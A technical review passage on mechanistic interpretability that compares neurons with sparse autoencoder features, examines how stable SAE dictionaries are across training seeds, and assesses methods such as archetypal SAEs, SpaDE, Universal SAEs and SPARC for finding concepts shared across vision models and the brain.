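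In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples of superposition. That November, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined both what makes each neuron in a language model fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

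Neurons may also be about as sparse as SAE features, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* when tracing how language models produce their answers. But readable neurons are less helpful if an explanation has to list thousands of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

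Cammarata's main evidence from vision comes from InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were. This suggests that the mixing in that layer came from the architecture, not from a shortage of neurons. However, the result is for a retrained convolutional network, and it doesn't make the neurons of an existing CLIP model easier to interpret. Gorton's work on the original InceptionV1 supports the opposing view for the early layers, since the SAE found curve detectors that no single neuron provided.

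Most comparisons between features and neurons in vision transformers don't establish which are more interpretable, because they use the wrong neurons. Pach and colleagues measured their very low monosemanticity scores on coordinates of CLIP's layer outputs, and Joseph and colleagues also compared their features with coordinates of the residual stream. Even people who consider neurons interpretable have little reason to expect these coordinates to be.

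CLIP's MLPs would allow a fairer comparison between neurons and SAE features. Each hidden unit adds its activation times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so the units already form a dictionary that reconstructs the MLP's output exactly. In ViT-B/32, this dictionary has 3,072 entries per layer. One of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for an MLP output in the middle of the network activates about 1,900 features per token to explain 98% of the variance, so its description of the output isn't obviously more compact. Researchers could keep only the strongest neurons on each token, compare the reconstruction with that of an SAE using the same number of features, and ask people to judge both sets of units. Even if the neurons did better, they would replace the SAE's dictionary only for the MLPs. CLIP's residual stream and final image vector also contain everything that attention has added, and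 attention has no equivalent hidden units.

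## Are the dictionaries stable, and does their linear picture fit?

Everyone who studies CLIP's neurons studies the same ones, but an SAE's features depend partly on the random seed used to set its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only this seed. On Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, they shared 30%.

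### How to compare two dictionaries

Features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity. If all directions have length 1, the average similarity of the pairs is

stability = (1/n) Σ dᵢ · d′π(i)

Paulo and Belrose prefer to count shared features. A feature is shared if the algorithm matches it to the same counterpart both when comparing encoder weights and when comparing decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A method that needs less compute matches each feature to its most similar counterpart, even if several features get the same one, and usually gives nearly the same answer.

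An average stability of 0.5 could mean that half the features reappear exactly and the rest have no counterpart, or that every feature reappears at an angle of 60° to the original. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the cosines form two groups, one high and one low, which is closer to the first case.

Vision SAEs also learn unstable dictionaries. Delisle and Tan compared three SAEs with 6,144 features each on a vision transformer. Only 29% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the median similarity between a feature and its closest match was 0.40. For comparison, the closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

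Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as the number of features or active features increased, and rose with longer training. They also found higher agreement among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, but at least one other group has found the opposite.

### Which features change?

A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the matched feature in the other SAE was just 0.10. Even with nine runs, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

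Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them harmed reconstruction much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

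Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Two perpendicular arrows can describe every point in a plane, and they still can after any rotation within it. Two SAEs can therefore learn different arrows for the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which some of the true directions lay in a shared plane.

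In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Stability therefore has to be checked separately, even when a feature's description is convincing.

### Same direction, different effect

Two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects instead. Li ablated a feature at one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change δ in the output tokens. Li then ablated the feature's partner from another run, which gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

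Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners, so the test is hard to pass by chance. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 photographs, and in one setting 552 features were active per token. Sparser dictionaries trained on more images may have quite different pass rates.

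At the edited layer itself, the same ratio equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and r is the partner's overall activation strength divided by the first feature's. If the directions are identical and the features are equally strong (c = r = 1), but ρ is 0.5, the ratio is 1, which is no better than ablating nothing. This calculation wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, compared with 3.4% for a rule that used only encoder and decoder cosines.

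### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in the activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, argue that this freedom contributes to the instability. Their design, which the DINOv2 dictionary with the "Elsewhere" features also uses, requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA, where the weights in W are never negative and each row adds up to 1

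Each row of A is one activation vector. All weighted averages of these rows form the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest region that contains every data point and has no dents or holes.

ImageNet yields over 250 million DINOv2 tokens, far too many to learn a weight for each token and each feature. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and used the cluster centres C in place of A. The centres are averages themselves, so their hull leaves out the most extreme activations. To compensate, a *relaxed* version lets each direction move a short distance out of the hull:

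D = WC + Λ, where no row of Λ is longer than δ

The constraint works with any of the usual activation rules, and Fel and colleagues applied it to a TopK SAE. These are their results for DINOv2 dictionaries of 2,000 features:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Average distance to nearest real activation (1 − cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
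| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Convex NMF (an older method) | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The relaxed version thus gave up only 0.2 percentage points of variance compared with TopK.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the features match known objects. They made twelve sets of images. Each image was a collage of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from a pool of 9 to 20. For each set, they trained an SAE on an encoder's pooled activations, with exactly as many features as there were objects in the pool. For each object, they found the single feature and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the image. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 94.5% for the relaxed version and 94.8% for the strict one, compared with 81.4% for TopK.

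The gain is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 equally common objects and 80% with 20. But the benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because its number of concepts is known, while nobody knows how many DINOv2 represents.

### Where does the stability come from?

The stability result is much less convincing than the collage result. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that each archetypal direction starts as one of the cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres. Two archetypal dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins, whereas the ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. Using the same seed for every run would make an ordinary SAE perfectly stable in the same sense.

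To remove this advantage, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia 160M from different random starting weights. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (1 − cosine) from a feature to its closest counterpart was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The constraint therefore slowed convergence, at least in this model.

Cosine similarity can also be misleading, because if all activations share a large average vector, directions built from them will look alike whatever else they represent. The average cosine between cluster centres for DINOv2 was 0.30 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean, and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung couldn't find it in the public code.

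The constraint might still help on DINOv2, but the published comparison can't show whether it does. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the collage benchmark, which doesn't depend on agreement between runs. Good starting points may have helped on that benchmark too, though k-means alone reached only 76.8%.

In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more stable by tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the autoencoder with a form of sparse coding. On CLIP ViT-B/16, this method's groups of similar features had more consistent sizes and centres across runs than those of the methods it was compared with.

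### What an SAE assumes about concepts

A dictionary could come out the same every time and still describe the encoder badly, if the encoder doesn't store concepts in the form that SAEs assume. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, define this form, the *linear representation hypothesis*, as x = Dz with three conditions:

- There are many more directions than dimensions.
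- Any two directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Only a few directions are active at once.

Chiaburu and colleagues add that a dictionary can meet all three conditions without its directions meaning anything to people. Real dictionaries don't strictly meet the second condition. In Fel and colleagues' TopK dictionary for DINOv2, the two most similar directions had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and in the relaxed archetypal dictionary the figure was 0.97.

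*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of SAE can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If the activations for three concepts cluster around 1, 2 and 3 along a single line, no such feature can fire for the middle cluster alone, because the side of the boundary that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends on the other features, so the regions where features are active can have more complicated shapes, but these depend mainly on the angle of the activation. TopK's fixed number of active features is also a problem if some concepts need more dimensions than others.

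Hindupur and colleagues tested the linear picture on artificial clusters. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that it couldn't. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

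They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to nearby points instead of to a direction. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ in the activation space, and

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax turns these scores into non-negative activations that add up to 1. Many are exactly zero, and the number of active features can vary with the input. SpaDE handled the clusters on which ReLU had failed. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, it had the most class-specific features, including perfect detectors for four classes, such as tench and French horn.

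This is reasonable evidence that the type of SAE affects what a single feature can detect, but it doesn't show that SpaDE is better in general. The ten classes were mutually exclusive, which suits a method designed to find separate clusters, whereas an ordinary photograph contains many concepts. The SAEs also had only 200 features for vectors of width 768, so the test provides little evidence about large dictionaries.

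### Picking features one at a time

Costa and colleagues focus on hierarchies. They suggest that a general concept and a specific one, such as "dog" and "retriever", have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level, such as two breeds, may overlap. To find such directions, they built an SAE around *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that starts with the remainder r = x (after subtracting an offset) and repeats three steps:

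1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with r.
2. Add that dot product to the feature's activation.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution from r.

With the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the algorithm represents the activation (1.2, 1.6) by picking the third atom at strength 2. This leaves no remainder, so it stops.

The algorithm never undoes a choice, which can be a drawback. For example, the first two atoms, each at strength 1, would reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly. But the third atom has the largest dot product with the activation, 1.4, so the algorithm picks it first and leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12).

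On an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged parent concepts with their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relationships between siblings. A matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relationships, provided the siblings weren't too similar. On CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. It also lets the user add features after training without making the reconstruction worse.

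The results on real encoders don't show that the extra variance comes from hierarchies, because a search that takes several steps should reconstruct better than a single matrix and a ReLU even without them. Bricken and colleagues' concern about strong encoders also applies, since the search may find structure that the network's own layers can't use. A more direct test would check whether the "dog" and "retriever" directions in CLIP are perpendicular, and whether the SAE picks them in that order.

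### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts, such as colour, temperature and the time of year, vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents several such concepts along curves and curved surfaces, which they call *manifolds*. They model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, which is related to the proposal that DINOv2's tokens are mixtures of landmarks.

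Suppose hue runs around a circle in a plane. An SAE could represent it with three directions 120° apart, which can reconstruct every hue exactly with at most two active at once. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*, because a small, fixed group of features covers the whole manifold. The SAE could also use twelve directions 30° apart, each responding to a narrow range of hues. The nearest direction is never more than 15° away, so a single active feature accounts for at least cos² 15°, or 93%, of the vector's squared length. This is *shattering*, and a tight limit on active features encourages it.

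Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that a mixture of many partly redundant features covered each manifold, far more than its number of dimensions required. They call this *dilution*. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

They suggest that this explains some of the instability between runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. In the hue example, rotating all twelve directions by 15° gives a dictionary that is just as good. But the matched directions would still have a cosine of 0.97, so there must be another explanation for the low cosines Paulo and Belrose found, such as coarser divisions or manifolds with more dimensions. Li's test would be more sensitive to the rotation. If only the nearest feature fires, two matched features are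 active together over just half their ranges, so ρ is about 0.5. Li's formula then gives about 1.03, and the pair fails the test at that layer.

To recover a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features whose activity is linked. They record each feature as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit a model borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The hᵢ terms account for how often each feature fires. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that features i and j tend to fire together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. A large Jᵢⱼ of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same manifold. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, the Jᵢⱼ values showed which features belonged together more clearly than the similarity of their directions did. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable because many features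 respond to a mixture of things.

They tested only a language model, but vision has obvious candidates, such as the orientation of the curves that Gorton's features detect. A feature for one orientation may be easy to name, but the network could represent the whole range of orientations as a single unit.

### Can one feature stand for a concept?

How much instability matters depends on the claim. If ablating DINOv2's toilet feature stops a segmentation layer from labelling toilets, that result holds even if no other SAE has the feature. But it doesn't show that DINOv2 represents toilets as a single unit, because another training run might split the same information into separate features for bowls and lids, or combine toilets and sinks in one feature.

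Claims that a concept is missing are weaker. Stevens and colleagues searched only one DINOv2 dictionary for a Brazil feature. If every learnable feature had a 40% chance of appearing in each run, a given feature would be absent from a single run 60% of the time and from all of five independent runs about 8% of the time. But Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the chances vary widely, so some features would appear within a few extra runs and others hardly ever would.

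Researchers can check a feature that matters to a conclusion by training a second SAE with a different seed, which takes fairly little compute. The comparison should include both the features' directions and where they are active, since Li's formula uses both. If the feature has no good counterpart in the second SAE, a group of features there may still serve the same function. Ablating that group would show whether the original result depends on how one SAE happened to divide the concept.

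## Do different vision models share features?

Many of the features one SAE finds can be missing from another SAE trained on the same encoder, so finding the same feature in different encoders would be informative. CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer start from separate random weights and are trained on different tasks. If all three have a feature for dog faces, it probably reflects something about photographs in general rather than a quirk of one network.

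### What counts as a match?

Researchers can compare two features from the same encoder by their directions. This doesn't work between encoders, because their coordinates are unrelated and their vectors may have different widths. Researchers instead run the same images through both models and check whether the two features are active on the same images or patches. *Beyond SAEs* compares the two approaches on CLIP, using SAEs trained from different seeds. Matching features by direction ranked the SAE methods by consistency in the same order as matching them by activation on 50,000 images.

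Two features can be active together without representing the same thing. ImageNet's photographs of tench, a fish, often show an angler holding one, so a fish feature in one model would correlate with a hand feature in another. Comparing patches instead of whole images helps, but attention can carry information about the fish into the patches that show the hand.

Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each model and then look for matching features, or they can train one dictionary for several models. Separate dictionaries can miss a shared feature because their random seeds differ. A joint dictionary avoids this problem, but its training rewards agreement between the models, which is what researchers want to test.

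### Neurons that match across models

In an early search for shared features, *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared individual neurons in five recognition models, including versions of CLIP and DINO, and three image generators. They produced 1,600 images with a generator and correlated its neurons' activations with those of each recognition model, across all images and positions. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches, then looked for generator neurons with a partner in every recognition model. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained. For the tench class, these included the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours and shading.

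The most strongly correlated pair of neurons in any two networks always passes the closest-match test, even if the correlation is weak. Requiring a partner in all five recognition models is much stricter. The matches also helped the researchers search for the generator input that would best reproduce a photograph. Making the matched neurons agree raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows more examples of such neurons, in CLIP models and image generators of four sizes.

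### Universal SAEs

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Each model i has its own encoder Wᵢ and decoder Dᵢ, but all three use the same list of 6,144 features:

z = TopK(Wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

x̂ⱼ = Dⱼz, for every model j

Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the three models at random.
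2. Encode a batch of its activations as z.
3. Use z to reconstruct the activations of all three models on the same images, and add up the errors.
4. Update the encoder and decoder of the chosen model.

Each feature therefore has a direction in every model, and a useful feature for SigLIP is one that also helps predict DINOv2's activations. The researchers used final-layer patch tokens from ImageNet and resized DINOv2's patch grid to match the others.

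The shared dictionary explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the supervised model's. SAEs trained separately on each model explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, respectively. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's was less accurate, but for every pair of models it was better than predicting the average activation.

Later attempts to rerun the method had mixed results. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) used the same three kinds of model and also found positive results. On average, the dictionary explained 61% of a model's variance from its own activations and 20% from another model's. But in *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a Universal SAE on DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders, and it explained only 11% of DINOv2's variance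 from DINOv2's own activations and practically none from CLIP's. Thasarathan and colleagues had noted that the method becomes sensitive to its settings as the number of models grows, which may explain some of the difference.

### Which features fire in all three models?

Thasarathan and colleagues first measured how evenly each feature's activity is spread across the models. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's firings that come from model i, its firing entropy is

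H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln 3

A feature that fires equally often in all three models scores 1, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. A feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. The scores peaked at 1 and near 0.6. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were at the upper peak, and few scored below 0.2.

The researchers also measured how often all three models activated a feature on the same patch, because a feature could fire equally often in two models but on different content, such as 1,000 dog patches in one and 1,000 car patches in the other. For roughly the 100 most important features, all three models agreed on the patch in 50% to 80% of firings. The overall rates were lower, at 27% of DINOv2's firings, 33% of the supervised model's and 34% of SigLIP's.

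These rates are probably well above chance for most features. If a feature fired on a random 10% of patches in each of three models, only 1% of its firings in one model would coincide with firings in both others. But chance agreement is much higher for features that fire on nearly every patch, and the importance measure, like Fel and colleagues', uses average activations, which tends to give common features higher scores.

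This also weakens the paper's conclusion that the most important features are the most universal. The number of times a feature fired in all three models correlated with its importance at 0.63, or 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 such firings. But both this count and the importance score tend to rise when a feature fires more often. Comparing features that fire equally often would remove this effect.

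The shared features cover yellow and blue, curves, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces and open animal jaws. The features specific to DINOv2 include several for perspective and shape, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. Some features specific to SigLIP cover both pictures and writing. One fires on star shapes and the word "star", and another on musical instruments and printed notes. This fits SigLIP's training on captions. Stevens and colleagues found abstract features in CLIP but not in DINOv2, which also fits, since CLIP was trained on captions too.

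Some features may seem specific to one model only because training left them dead, meaning they never fire, for the others. In the rerun by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, 31% of the features were dead for CLIP's image encoder, compared with 9% for DINOv2. A separate SAE trained on SigLIP could show whether that model really lacks a feature for vanishing points.

### Making an image for each model

A heatmap shows where a feature is active, but not what each model responds to there. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore optimised a separate image for each model to activate the same feature k:

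xᵢ* = the image x that maximises zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)

Here zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the feature's activation when model i encodes image x, and R penalises unnatural images. Without this penalty, the optimisation tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns.

For many features, including those for curves, crosses and keypads, the three images were recognisably similar. They also showed differences that the heatmaps did not. DINOv2's versions of simple patterns were larger, and for a feature that fires on brown grass, some models' images contained birds, so the feature may respond partly to animals in those models. The comparison is visual and uses selected features, so it is more useful for finding imperfect matches than for estimating how many good matches there are.

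### SPARC

A Universal SAE selects active features separately for each model, so two models can have different active features for the same image. SPARC prevents this by adding up the models' raw scores and using the 64 features with the highest totals for every model, although each model keeps its own activation strengths. The loss also trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

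Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs, using DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. For each of the 8,192 features, they collected the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each model. They then computed the Jaccard similarity between two models' label counts, which is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the models have no labels in common.

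| Method | Forces the same features on | Rewards reconstructing other models | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| SPARC without the extra loss | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| Separate choice of features | No | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate choice, no extra loss | No | No | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | No | Yes | 0.22 |

Most of the gain comes from forcing the same features to be active for every model, which also makes the test easier. With 64 of 8,192 features active per image, each feature is active on about 880 of the 112,699 test images on average. Those images are the same for every model, so each model's top 50 images for a feature must come from the same small set. A feature can also be active for DINOv2 mainly because CLIP gave it a high score.

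SPARC's reconstruction results have a similar problem. On average, one model's code explained 51% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 29% for the Universal SAE. But in the paper's definition of SPARC's codes, all the models help choose the active features, including the model whose activations the code is meant to predict. A fairer comparison would let only the model producing the code choose its active features.

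SPARC is useful even if it overstates how much the models agree, because its shared features let people search for a named object with DINOv2, which was trained without text. In a test on everyday scenes, DINOv2's heatmaps overlapped with the correct outlines nearly as much as heatmaps from CLIP's ordinary image–text similarity did (0.143 against 0.157).

### Comparing clusters instead of directions

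*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) compares four vision transformers without training a joint dictionary. The models share an architecture but differ in training. One learned from class labels, and the other three are CLIP, DINO and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. The paper treats concepts as clusters of activations, which can have curved shapes, rather than as SAE features.

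For each layer, the researchers compressed the activations with UMAP, grouped them into clusters, and gave each image region a score for how strongly it belonged to each cluster. To compare two models, they checked whether pairs of regions that were close together in one model's clusters were also close in the other's:

alignment = 1 − average over pairs of |s(i, j) − s′(i, j)|

Here s and s′ measure how similar the cluster memberships of regions i and j are in the two models. This works even if the models have different numbers of clusters, and the result can also be broken down by concept.

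In every pair of models, early layers were more alike than late ones. DINO and MAE were the most similar pair, and their closest matches at layer 6 included clusters for zebra stripes and for blurriness. This suggests that the models learn similar basic patterns and then specialise, and that matches are hardest to find in the final layer, where Universal SAEs are trained.

Some of the decline with depth may come from the method. Two runs on the *same* model also agreed less in later layers, with agreement levelling off at around 0.84 for most models. The clustering also left many regions unassigned, especially in early layers. Unassigned regions look similar, so they can raise the alignment even when the models share no concept.

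### Does joint training create the matches?

Thasarathan and colleagues matched their universal features with those of separate SAEs for the same models. Only 23% of the features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the supervised model had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while none of the random baseline vectors did. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses.

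SAEs trained from different seeds normally learn somewhat different features, which could explain many of the missing counterparts. A better baseline would be a second separate SAE trained from another seed. If it reproduced 30% of the first SAE's features, the universal dictionary would differ from the first SAE no more than another training run does. The 1,000 features that most often fired in all three models had closer counterparts, with average similarities of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the supervised model and 0.40 for SigLIP. This is better evidence that separately trained SAEs learn some of the same features.

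Joint training also discourages features that belong to one model, because a feature that helps only SigLIP uses up one of a limited number of active features without improving the other reconstructions. Crosscoders, which also learn one set of features for several models, have the same problem in language models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that the standard training objective practically never produces a feature that contributes to only one model. The paper therefore reserves some features for each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard objective overestimates what two models share when their activations differ greatly.

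Zhu and Luo apply a similar remedy to vision, with one dictionary shared by three models and a private one for each. The shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. But each model used its own activations to choose features from the shared dictionary, so three separate dictionaries placed side by side could also reconstruct all three models well without sharing any features. Zhu and Luo's loss discourages this, and using the shared features to find the same image in another model worked much better than chance, though it was still not very accurate.

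They then tested the shared dictionary on CLIP, which they had left out of training. It explained about half the variance, but only after they had trained a linear layer to adapt CLIP's activations to the dictionary. Repeating the test on an untrained encoder, with the same kind of adapter, would show how much of this result depends on what CLIP has learned.

### A stricter test on 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough controls in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, though they didn't use SAEs. They analysed 162 models separately, so no training objective rewarded agreement between models. For each model, they measured the similarity between its representations of every pair of 22,248 object photographs, and summarised these similarities with 50 non-negative dimensions. They then matched the dimensions one to one between models.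 For each dimension, they averaged the squared cosine similarity between its scores and those of its matches.

Matching algorithms find the best available partner even in unrelated data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with shuffled photographs and used the result to correct the scores. On the corrected scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match in every model. The dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model typically agreed at 0.84, which makes 0.54 about 64% of a realistic maximum. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to 0.

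Overlap between particular training datasets is unlikely to be the main cause of the matches. Seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different training collections had similar average scores, and moving from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to its larger version made no clear difference. However, most of these collections contain similar kinds of photographs, and extreme differences in training data did affect the scores. In a separate group of models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Comparing only models with no training images in common would test the effect of overlap more directly.

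The most widely shared dimensions usually represented recognisable kinds of object, such as animals or food. People found no clear theme in only 4% of the most shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. But shared dimensions were no more important to a model's similarities than the others. This is another reason to doubt the link between universality and importance in Universal SAEs.

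This is good evidence that vision models learn some of the same broad categories. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of narrower features in an SAE, because Mahner and colleagues allowed only 50 dimensions per model and their method can't recover features in superposition.

### Comparing features with the brain

If features recur because of the structure of the visual world, some might resemble activity in the brain. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted recordings from a visual area of the macaque brain, with a correlation of 0.74. The more shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted people's similarity judgements slightly better than the less shared half (42% against 37%, where chance is 33%).

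Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with brain activity more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*. They used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs, and trained SAEs on every layer of six image encoders. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they found the feature whose activations across the photographs were most similar to the voxel's activity.

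The highest similarity for any voxel in any person was 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was only 0.24. The measure is essentially a correlation, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. Noise in the recordings limits how high any match can score, but each voxel's best match was selected from well over 100,000 features per vision transformer. Even if those features were unrelated to the photographs, the best of them would reach about 0.05 by chance with 9,000 photographs.

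The average match is therefore better than random noise, but even an untrained network's features can track brightness or contrast, which also affect brain activity. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares models with brain scans, using untrained networks as a control, and finds that trained networks do better on average. The same control would show how much of the similarity to SAE features comes from learning.

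Mao and colleagues also found that the features most similar to face-selective brain areas responded to faces, and they found similar results for bodies, scenes, words and food. This is encouraging, but they compared the features' scores before the ReLU, when each score is just a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. The match may therefore come from the encoder itself and not depend on the sparse dictionary.

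## What happens to features as an encoder is trained and adapted?

An encoder's vectors keep the same width throughout training and fine-tuning, so an SAE trained on one version will run on any other. To measure what has changed, researchers train an SAE on one version, freeze it, and use it on both versions' activations for the same photographs. Each feature keeps its number and direction, so they can check whether it still fires on the same ones. Training a new SAE for each version would make this harder, because two SAEs can learn different features even from identical activations.

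A frozen dictionary may no longer fit the encoder after more training, so it can exaggerate how much disappears and can't identify anything truly new. Suppose an encoder represents dogs along the direction (1, 0). After more training, it represents them along (0, 1), and its later layers have adjusted to the change. The frozen dog feature is now zero for every dog, even though the encoder has lost no information. A newly learned concept has no feature in the frozen dictionary, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or in the activity of unrelated features.

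Researchers should therefore first check how well the dictionary reconstructs the changed model's activations, because reconstruction can be very poor. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE trained on the final checkpoint (saved copy) of a small language model failed on early checkpoints from the same training run.

### PatchSAE

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi et al., 2025) uses a frozen dictionary to study how CLIP adapts to new tasks. Its SAE, PatchSAE, takes the patch and CLS tokens at CLIP's second-to-last layer as input. It uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and about 149 features are active per token.

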